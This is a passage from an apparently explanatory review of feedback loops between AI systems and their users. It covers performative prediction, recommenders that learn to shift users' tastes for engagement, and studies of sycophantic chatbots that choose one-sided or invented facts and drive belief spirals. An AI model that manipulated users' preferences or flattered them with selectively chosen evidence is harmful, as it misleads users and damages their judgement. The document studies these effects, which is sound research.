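The gap to the fixed point now shrinks if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the fixed point is s/(1 + δ − b). A company can therefore make retraining converge at any feedback strength by choosing a large enough δ.

Suppose s is 0.1 and b is 1.5. Without a penalty, the predictions are 0.1, 0.25, 0.48, 0.81 and so on, growing without limit. With δ = 1, they are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 and so on, levelling off at 0.2. The real average outcome at that point is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, twice what the penalised model predicts. This may not matter to a site that uses predictions only to rank items, but it would matter to an advertiser who pays by predicted clicks.

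If only the order matters, a company can instead rescale its predictions after each round to keep their overall size constant. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the order of the stable signals, however strong the positive feedback, as long as b is the same for every item and the starting predictions are not the exact reverse of the signal. Convergence takes longer as b grows relative to the signal.

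These results show that a feedback loop can converge even when the model's influence is strong. With the same users, a loop that diverges under one training method can converge under another. Earlier guarantees applied mainly when the model's influence was weak. Hardt goes further by assuming that the outcome rises or falls in proportion to the prediction. Without such an assumption, the problem is harder. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports that although a stable model always exists when influence is strong but continuous, finding one is PPAD-hard, which means that computer scientists know no efficient method that works in every case.

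The earlier ranking example, with its two health articles about sugar, violates Hardt's assumptions in two ways. Hardt requires every item to keep appearing in the data, but when the site had room for only one article, the other stopped getting any readers. When the site had room for both, clicks depended on which article scored higher, not by how much. Either order was then stable, so an early lead could last.

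Perdomo's and Hardt's basic models also assume that people have no memory, so the same predictor always produces the same data, however long it has been in use. Jiang and colleagues' equation for drifting interests has the same form as Hardt's, with b equal to 1 + k, but in theirs the quantity that grows is the user's interest. A training penalty that shrinks predictions can't shrink an interest the user has already acquired.

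### An accurate explanation and a pleasing one

Feedback strength may well differ between items. Hardt allows for this and notes that the stable model then need not rank items in the same order as their stable signals. Suppose a chatbot can give an accurate explanation or a pleasing but wrong one, and that it gives an explanation more often and more confidently the more approval it expects. Approval here is a score, not a percentage. The accurate explanation has s = 0.6 and b = 0.2, because parents judge it mostly on its content. The wrong one has s = 0.4 and b = 0.6, because confident repetition raises its approval more. The company's first model predicts zero approval for both.

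| Round of retraining | Accurate explanation | Pleasing but wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.922 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The wrong explanation overtakes the accurate one in the third round and stays ahead. Each score settles at a fixed value, but the company ends up with a stable preference for the wrong answer. If it had checked only the first two rounds, it would have concluded that its users preferred the accurate explanation.

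The reversal comes entirely from the difference in b, because the order never changes when the feedback strengths are equal. The two settle at 0.75 and 0.5 if b is 0.2 for both, and at 1.5 and 1.0 if b is 0.6 for both.

Hardt's formulas also imply that a penalty can undo the reversal. With a penalty of δ, the accurate explanation settles at 0.6/(0.8 + δ) and the other at 0.4/(0.4 + δ). The two are equal when δ is 0.4, and at δ = 1 the accurate explanation leads by 0.33 to 0.29. A heavy penalty weakens the influence of past predictions, so the ranking moves closer to the one the stable signals would give.

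A company could in principle detect the problem early. Hardt shows that, without a penalty, b is the latest change in a prediction divided by the change before it. For the wrong explanation, that is (0.64 − 0.40)/(0.40 − 0) = 0.6 after only two rounds. Real data are noisy, and the calculation fails if tastes change for other reasons. But a company that retrains regularly already has the necessary records.

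### The stable part of what a company measures

This example assumed that the accurate explanation had the higher stable signal. Suppose instead that parents prefer to hear that sugar is to blame even before any chatbot has influenced them, so that the wrong explanation has s = 0.6 and the accurate one 0.4. With b = 0.2 for both, retraining settles at 0.75 for the wrong explanation and 0.5 for the accurate one. The loop works exactly as Hardt describes, and no penalty on large predictions would change the order.

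Retraining recovers the stable part of whatever the company measures. In the clicks example, Hardt calls s "quality", but it means what people would click on if the ranking had no effect. Like the Music Lab's measure of quality, this definition suits songs better than factual questions. A company that tunes its system for satisfaction will get stable satisfaction, and whether that coincides with correctness depends on the users.

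The same reasoning applies to language models that learn from text written by earlier models. If a fixed share of each round's training text comes from an independent human source and the rest from the latest model, Hardt proves that the model's answers converge to those of the human source. Suppose people blame sugar in 30% of cases and the model's rate starts at 50%. If half of each round's text is human, the model's rate falls to 40%, 35% and 32.5% over three rounds. If only a tenth is human, the rate falls to 48%, 46.2% and 44.6%, still approaching 30% but more slowly. Convergence is slower still if companies keep all old text and add to it. The result requires the human source to be independent. Once people repeat in their own writing what a chatbot told them, the 30% can rise.

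### When a system can gain by changing its users

Retraining changes people as a side effect, because each version just fits the latest data. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to plan ahead, choosing actions that earn the most total reward over a period called the planning horizon. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues note in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) that Google has moved towards using it for recommendations. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, such a system can earn more reward by first moving users towards the easier ones.

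Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could shift towards what they expected to see in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The users all started with similar tastes. They chose less randomly if their tastes moved to either of two other ranges, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. The researchers then judged the choices separately by the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

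| Recommender | By tastes at the time (engagement) | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. A company that tracked only engagement would have missed this. The penalised version earned about 30% less engagement than the planning recommender but did far better on the other two measures.

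Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a planning system would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes. The experiment therefore shows that such a system can learn to do this, and that engagement figures would not reveal it, but it does not show how often this happens on real platforms.

### Incentives that a company adds by accident

A system that optimises only for the next click gains nothing from changing a user's future tastes, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that keeping systems this short-sighted is harder than it sounds. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger et al. call the incentive to make users more predictable *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and *revealed* if the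 system would learn to act on it.

One test of this used a simple game. In each round, a learner chooses between an option that adds half a point immediately and one that adds a full point in the next round. The learner's objective counts only the current round, so it should always take the immediate half point, and ordinary learners almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often chose the delayed reward, although each was still set to ignore the future. Learners that happened to choose it scored higher when compared, so selection favoured them. Short-sighted Q-learning, a common method, failed even without selection. In three of five runs it kept choosing the delayed reward about 80% to 90% of the time, because its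 past choices were correlated with its current ones, which distorted its estimates.

In a toy news recommender, selection also made predictions improve sooner and users' interests change faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing an article raises interest in its topic, so some change was inevitable, but selection increased it. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

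The result matters because companies do this kind of selection themselves. A company that tests several short-sighted recommenders for three months and keeps the one with the most engagement at the end has given the selection process a three-month horizon. If that version has the most engagement because it made its users easier to please, the company will keep it even though no one intended that effect. Gilbert and colleagues call such business decisions "human-driven RL" (reinforcement learning).

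### Short-sighted systems shift tastes too

Hiding a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes does not stop it from changing them. Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction as the planner, but less strongly. It scored 1.99 when judged by the users' original tastes, less than a third of the penalised planner's score.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022) give a mathematical reason in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. In their model, a user's liking for an item ranges from −1 to 1. Each time the user sees an item, their tastes move a little towards it if they like it and away from it if they dislike it. If a recommender keeps showing the same item, each showing divides 1/a² − 1 by (1 + η)², where a is the user's liking for the item and η is how easily their tastes move.

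Suppose η is 0.1 and the user starts with a faint liking of 0.2 for an item. The liking rises to 0.47 after 10 showings, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. The recommender can produce this change without planning it, simply by finding an item the user does not dislike and continuing to show it. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising ratings is almost trivial when tastes behave this way, because nearly any mildly liked item will do. High ratings would then be weak evidence that a company had understood its users. The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern note would have the opposite effect.

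They propose instead to recommend items that users enjoy while leaving their tastes roughly where they started, and they show that this is possible if the supply of items is varied enough. This seems a reasonable aim for films or music. It works less well for beliefs, because a parent who changes their mind after reading about the sugar trials has also moved from where they started. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments. A chatbot rewarded for keeping users as they were would have an incentive not to correct them.

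## How agreeable answers change beliefs, and how those beliefs return to the model

A parent who suspects that sugar makes children hyperactive asks a chatbot what happens when children eat too much of it. The chatbot describes an unruly birthday party and a school class that misbehaved after Halloween. Both stories may be true, but the chatbot picked them because they fitted the parent's suspicion, and the parent counts them as two new pieces of evidence. Answers like these can create a feedback loop through people's beliefs only if they change minds and some of that change reaches the data used to train later models.

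### Examples chosen to fit a guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that flawless reasoning would not protect the parent. The user in its model updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An impartial chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, so each batch brings the user closer to the truth. An agreeable chatbot draws them from the world as it would be if the user's guess were right, but the user believes they come from the world as it is.

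Suppose 60% of stories about sugary parties would involve wild behaviour if sugar were to blame, and 40% if it were not. Parents who are 30% sure that sugar is to blame voice that view in 30 of every 100 conversations and the opposite view in the rest, and the chatbot draws a story as if the voiced view were true. Parents then hear a story of wild behaviour 46% of the time, which raises their belief to 39%, and a story of calm behaviour 54% of the time, which lowers it to 22%. Their average belief is still 30%, so as a group they have learned nothing.

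However, if individual parents keep asking, about 30 in 100 end up almost certain that sugar is to blame and about 70 almost certain that it is not, whatever the truth is. With an impartial chatbot, all 100 would approach the truth.

This mechanism requires only that the user be wrong about how the chatbot chose its examples. It does not depend on people's habit of looking for examples that fit their own guesses, which psychologists have long known about and which people often show when they type a search query.

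### A number-guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a GPT-5.1 chatbot their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then gave them another set of numbers.

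| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing examples (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

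The fivefold gap between random examples and the default chatbot is the most striking result, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Also, 16.1% of the people who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. People whose guesses kept failing may have given up. If a similar share left before giving a final guess, and all of them would have guessed wrong, the success rate with random examples would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still far above the default chatbot's 5.9%.

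The planned comparisons of discovery rates gave weaker evidence. The rate was 8.4% with examples that fitted a guess and 14.1% with examples that contradicted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test. Contradicting examples may have helped less than random ones because 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "even numbers in rising order", whereas a random set can rule out both.

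The results on confidence are much firmer. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones. This is good evidence that examples chosen to confirm a wrong guess keep people confident in it. But the game took about five minutes and nobody was attached to their guess, so it provides little evidence about beliefs people have held for years.

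### A hundred rounds with an agreeable chatbot

Some chatbot users have come to hold alarming beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project documented almost 300 such cases.

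To find out whether agreement alone could cause such a spiral, Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations about a question with one true and one false answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70% sure of the false answer states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true answer and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
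3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. An agreeable one makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the fact.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Users start undecided, at 50%. Each answer multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5, so four answers in a row for the false side raise the user's confidence in it to 60%, 69%, 77% and 84%. The researchers count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Reaching 99% takes 12 more answers for the false side than for the true one.

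An impartial chatbot produces such a run of bad luck in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations, while one that always agrees produces it in about half, because it builds on whichever opinion the user happens to state early on. The researchers varied the share of agreeable answers in steps of 10 percentage points and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. Even at 10%, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

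A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused some spirals in testing, but fewer than the agreeable chatbot at every level. Invented facts therefore explain only part of the problem. The rest comes from a loop inside the conversation, in which each answer shifts the user's opinion and that opinion determines the next answer.

### How true facts can mislead

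Suppose a user has doubts about the flu vaccine, and the day's news includes a report of one child's severe allergic reaction and a study that found no link between vaccines and autism. A chatbot that never invents anything can still support the user's doubts by mentioning only the allergic reaction.

In the simulation's terms, a truthful but agreeable chatbot can support the false answer unless both of its facts favour the true one. That gives it a supporting fact 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When the user states the true answer, the chatbot mentions a fact for the false side only if it has nothing else, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). The chance that the next answer supports the false belief therefore depends on how strongly the user already holds it:

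| User's confidence in the false belief | Impartial chatbot | Always agreeable, true facts only | Always agreeable, may invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

Truthfulness helps, because an undecided user still gets more facts for the true side. But once the user's confidence in the false belief passes about 71%, most answers support that belief. An undecided user reaches that level after getting three more answers for the false side than for the true one. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the truthful chatbot caused fewer spirals than the one that invented facts, but significantly more than an impartial one.

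The protection also depends on the chatbot having few facts to choose from. With ten facts instead of two, more than 99% of the time it would find one that supports the false belief, and it would mislead users almost as badly as a chatbot that made things up. Most contested subjects offer far more than ten.

### What a warning changes

The simulated users described so far trusted the chatbot completely. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew exactly how an agreeable chatbot chooses its claims, but not how often this one chose claims that way. These users estimated that from its answers while working out the question itself.

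Warned users fell into far fewer spirals, but when 10% to 50% of answers were agreeable, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they became rarer again because constant agreement is easy to notice. An agreeable chatbot that stated only true facts was harder for warned users to detect and caused more spirals among them than one that invented facts, perhaps because a selection of true facts looks more like ordinary evidence.

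Someone can know a strategy and still be swayed by it, which the researchers compare to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, but a flagged defendant is still 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 people. The prosecutor gets these convictions by controlling what evidence is available, even though the judge reasons correctly from it.

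In this model, though, the remaining risk for a warned user is small. A general result in probability implies that someone who starts undecided and correctly understands the source will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about once in 99 times, averaged over the levels of agreeableness they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small risk affects many people when a product has a billion users.

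All of these are simulations of ideal reasoners. The researchers describe them as an upper bound on how well people could resist an agreeable chatbot, but this is doubtful. Someone who ignores the chatbot, forgets most of what it wrote or asks a friend would be safer than a simulated user who has no other source and keeps talking for 100 rounds. People can also do worse than the simulated user. Torres continued to spiral even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him. The simulations show that agreement can cause a spiral even when the user's reasoning has no faults, but only experiments with people can show how large the effect is.

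### Being told that you were right

The largest body of experimental evidence on personal advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. They also endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, which the researchers had chosen because other Reddit users judged the writer to be in the wrong.

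Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared agreeable replies with replies that disapproved of what the person had done. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

| Experiment | What participants did | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
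|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (804 people) | Imagined a conflict and read a warm or a neutral reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 2b (801 people) | Imagined a conflict and read a reply labelled as written by a person or by AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 3 (800 people) | Discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, which is the best guide to ordinary use, but a change of one point on a seven-point scale is still substantial after one short chat. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a disapproving reply in the chat, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one.

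Neither a warm tone nor the AI label significantly changed these effects. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought AI had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much. This suggests that labelling AI advice may not protect people from it.

The same participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore observed two steps of the feedback loop together, since the answers that made people surer of themselves also scored higher on these measures of satisfaction. The researchers did not retrain a model on the ratings.

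The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves, rather than agreement making them surer. It is also unclear how many participants in the live chat ended up with less accurate beliefs. They chose conflicts similar to ones in which Reddit users had blamed the writer, but nobody assessed who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so the effect may have faded by the time anyone had a chance to apologise.

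### Political opinions, and a result in the other direction

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but thought the disagreeable one was highly biased. They therefore probably would not have realised they needed to discount what the agreeable chatbot told them.

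The researchers separated the effects of two features of agreeable chatbots, one-sided facts and validation. One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation more. This fits the models of Batista and Griffiths and of Chandra and colleagues, in which the choice of evidence causes the harm. A developer who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts might make the chatbot less popular without making it less misleading.

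However, agreeable advice does not always harden opinions. Human Progress quotes the abstract of a paper on an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 decisions from economics and the social sciences. The AI flattered users and gave more reasons for the choice they were already leaning towards. On average, though, its advice moved them away from that choice. Most experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite.

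These findings may be compatible if users are swayed mainly by reasons that are new to them. Suppose someone has already thought of four reasons for a choice and none against it. A chatbot that repeats those four and adds two against is one-sided, but the only new information counts against the choice. Batista and Griffiths assume instead that every example is new, as it was in the number game. If this explanation is right, an agreeable chatbot is more dangerous when it can keep supplying new support for a belief than when the user already knows the case for it.

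The experiments also differ in what they compare. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, but someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs to know how its advice compares with no advice. An agreeable chatbot could be worse than a critical one but still better than no advice.

Experiments with a single conversation may also miss effects that build up. Glickman and Sharot (2025) studied repeated interaction in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* and, according to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that biases can grow as people and AI systems respond to each other. Studying repeated interaction comes closer to capturing a complete loop. However, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) object in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that much of the laboratory evidence comes from artificial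 tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

Some evidence also comes from conversations in which users became deluded. *Characterizing the spiral* describes work by Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed a delusion or told users that they had grand significance. This is a correlation. Endorsement may keep users talking, or deeply absorbed users may both talk for longer and steer the chatbot into endorsing their delusions.

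### Counting the same evidence twice

A chatbot that learns from its users can pass one person's mistake on to others. Qiu and colleagues study a possible end state they call *lock-in*, in which a population and a model become confident in a false belief and new evidence no longer corrects it.

Their model has N members, one AI system and N − 1 users, all estimating the same number, such as how much sugar raises a child's activity (the right answer is about zero). In every round, each user makes a new, imperfect observation and combines these private observations with the AI's current estimate. The AI learns from the users' combined estimates. No member accounts for the users' earlier views already being part of the AI's estimate, so they all count the same evidence more than once.

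The weight that the AI gives to each user's belief is λ₁, and the weight that each user gives to the AI's belief is λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. Confidence here is precision, or one divided by the variance of an estimate, and precisions add up when someone combines independent pieces of evidence. The confidence of the combined beliefs then follows two rules:

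user's next confidence = private evidence + λ₂ × AI's confidence

AI's next confidence = private evidence + (N − 1) × λ₁ × each user's confidence

Putting the second rule into the first gives a user's confidence two rounds later:

user's confidence after two rounds = evidence + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × user's confidence now

Each pass through the loop therefore multiplies old confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 0.9, an observation's total weight grows to at most ten times what it should be (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Old observations all end up with about the same inflated weight, so users become overconfident but their estimates still approach the truth.

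If the factor is 1.1, old confidence grows by 10% on every trip. Real evidence grows only in proportion to time, so new observations soon make almost no difference, and the earliest ones decide where the estimate settles. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, beliefs approached the truth at factors of 0.9 and 1.0 and settled on a false value in every run at 1.1. The condition for lock-in is therefore:

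(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

This result applies to the combined belief, although the paper's theorem uses the symbol for a user's private average. The private average always approaches the truth, and the proof concerns the combined belief.

The researchers call this condition relatively weak. With 100 users, it holds once both weights exceed 0.1. But it is weak only if λ₁ does not shrink as the number of users grows, and the researchers note that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group. If the AI gives all its users combined the weight of one person, then λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the factor is λ₂. Lock-in then happens only if users trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. The same is true of a personalised chatbot that has one user and takes that user's view at face value.

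The theorem also counts any value other than the exact truth as false. If 100 users' first estimates are each off by about 10 points in random directions, their average is typically off by only about 1 point, and locking in that error would do little harm. Lock-in is much more serious if the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction. If most people hear about wild birthday parties long before they hear about the trials, their errors do not cancel, and they may be too confident to change their minds by the time the trials appear.

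Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who consulted an AI authority on topics such as population decline. The authority learned its views from the group. On all four topics, the group converged on one of two extreme positions. But Qiu and colleagues had told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, and had instructed them to take an unambiguous stance and not to say that an issue was complex. These instructions encouraged much of the convergence, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

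### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website over a year. They could not observe users' beliefs, so they measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, on the theory that variety falls before a population's beliefs lock in.

A language model listed the concepts in each conversation. The researchers arranged more than five million of these concepts in a tree, with broad categories near the trunk and specific ideas at the tips. Two concepts counted as similar if they shared a small branch. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

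If the loop was narrowing people's ideas, variety should have fallen over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When all concepts were included, it fell in both groups.

They then looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, because each version had learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could examine, although other measures gave mixed results for one of the three. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

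The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety fell. A sudden change at a switch date suggests the new version mattered, but versions differ in many ways besides the age of their training data. A new version might write in a different style, refuse different requests or be better at a few common tasks, and any of these could change what people write to it. People who found the chatbot unhelpful may also have left, and others could have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, although the researchers doubt such moves would explain the large differences on moral and political concepts.

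Variety is also a poor measure of correctness. If parents stopped asking about sugar because a chatbot had convinced them it was harmless, variety would fall but their beliefs would improve. The WildChat results are consistent with a loop between people and models, but they don't show that people's beliefs became more uniform, let alone less accurate.

### When training on a model's own output stays stable

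People often publish what a chatbot wrote for them, and developers may later collect that text as training data. A bias can then return to the model without changing anyone's mind. *Data Feedback Loops* gives a limit on how far this process can go.

Suppose each round adds m new examples from people and k from the latest model. Let a be the largest amount by which a newly trained model's bias can exceed the bias of its training data. If E is the model's eventual excess over the human rate, the training data have an excess of at most E × k/(m + k), because only the model's share carries it. Training can add another a, so at worst:

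E = E × k/(m + k) + a

This gives E = a × (m + k)/m. Suppose people blame sugar in 30% of cases and training adds 2 percentage points. The model's rate then can't exceed 34% when the model produces half of the new data, 40% when it produces 80%, or 70% when it produces 95%. The bias therefore stays bounded as long as people keep supplying some of the new data, but the bound is useful only if a is small.

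How much a feedback loop amplifies bias depends on how closely the model's outputs match the proportions in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of a set of photos show nurses, the rest show doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every photo "nurse", while one that samples from its predicted probabilities will give that label about two-thirds of the time.

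Taori and Hashimoto tested this with repeated rounds of training. Half the pictures in one image collection showed dogs, and the share the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even when the model supplied 80% of the new labels. Its accuracy improved over the same period because it had more data.

The result was very different for photos of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so *a* was large, and the share reached 97% within 16 rounds. Over the same rounds, the share of people labelled as men rose in activities where most people were men.

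For text, the researchers compared sampling with *beam search*, which looks for the most likely passage as a whole. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average number per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which was more than the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated *a* from the first model alone, and beam search was not guaranteed to stay within that estimate. The share of passages with toxic language fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with beam search, because the first model was less toxic than its data.

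Like Hardt's result on models that learn from earlier models' text, this limit holds only if the new human data are independent of the model, as they were by design in the experiments. Suppose instead that people's own writing picks up a share h of the model's excess. The limit becomes:

E = a × (m + k)/(m × (1 − h))

With 2 points of added bias and 80% model-written data, the limit on the excess is 10 points if h is zero and 20 points if h is one half. As h approaches 1, the limit grows without bound, because people's own writing does less and less to correct the model. The experiments on advice and politics suggest that h is above zero just after a conversation. Its long-run value depends on how much of the change in belief lasts and how much of it people write down where a developer will collect it.

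## What studies of recommendation platforms have found

On a live platform, all the steps of a feedback loop run at once, and outsiders cannot see the training data or retrain the system. Researchers study such platforms mainly in three ways.

In an *automated-account audit*, researchers program accounts to click on or watch chosen items and record what the platform then recommends. If two accounts differ only in what they watched, any difference in their recommendations beyond the platform's ordinary randomness must be caused by that viewing. Because these accounts have no beliefs to change and follow their script whatever the platform recommends, an audit cannot measure how recommendations affect people.

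A *browsing log* records what real people saw and clicked. Researchers can use it to measure how many people reach a misleading video and by what route, but they can't easily tell whether recommendations influenced someone to watch a lot of such videos or the person went looking for them out of their own taste.

A *randomised feed experiment* changes the feeds of randomly chosen users, so later differences in behaviour or opinion between them and other users are effects of the change. Most of these experiments last days or weeks.

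These methods have produced good evidence that platforms optimise for engagement and that recommendations respond to it, but mixed evidence on whether the resulting recommendations change people. None of the studies below tracked a bias through successive rounds of retraining to see whether it grew.

### Vaccine books on Amazon

Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, measured accuracy directly. In May 2020 they ran 48 searches on ten vaccine topics every day for 15 days, without logging in, and sorted the results in five ways. Of the 3,180 distinct products that appeared in the top ten results, 10.5% promoted health misinformation and 9.0% debunked it.

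One of the five sort orders was average customer rating, a direct measure of satisfaction. It favoured misinformation more than any other order, including Amazon's default, while sorting by newest arrivals favoured accurate products. This is some of the most direct evidence from a live platform that ranking by user approval can promote errors. But the people who rate an anti-vaccine book probably agreed with it before they bought it, so its rating may reveal little about what other shoppers would think. Sorting by price also favoured misinformation, which suggests that part of the bias came from the products on sale.

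Recommendations on Amazon's product pages leaned further toward misinformation. The researchers recorded 16,815 of them, covering 1,853 distinct products. Of these products, 13% promoted misinformation and 2% debunked it, a gap of 11 percentage points. The gap rises to 42 points when each product is counted every time Amazon recommended it, so Amazon was repeating misleading recommendations far more often than accurate ones. Some of the searches that led to these pages, such as "anti vaccine books", were bound to skew the recommendations toward misinformation.

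In August 2020, Juneja and Mitra tested how Amazon's recommendations respond to a user's actions by running 40 accounts for seven days. Four accounts were controls. Each of the other 36 repeated one of six actions, such as clicking on a book or following its author, using books that were all misleading, all neutral or all accurate. Amazon's homepage changed for accounts that clicked on books. Those that clicked on misleading books saw more misinformation as the days passed, and by the fourth day every homepage recommendation that the researchers checked promoted it. Accounts that also added the misleading books to their shopping cart saw somewhat less misinformation. Accounts that clicked on neutral books got only neutral recommendations.

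That is a large change, but the study used only two accounts for each combination of action and type of book, and the researchers checked only the first two products in each group of homepage recommendations. They also did not test whether clicking on accurate books afterwards would have reversed the change. The product page for *Reasons to Vaccinate*, an accurate book, also recommended several misleading books.

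Juneja and Mitra describe a feedback loop in which Amazon learns that people who view misleading books go on to buy others, and so recommends those books to the next person. This would explain why the recommendations they found for misleading books under "What other items customers buy after viewing this item" were mostly for other misleading books. But they could not observe real customers' purchases or Amazon's retraining, and they bought nothing with their own accounts.

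### Conspiracy videos on YouTube

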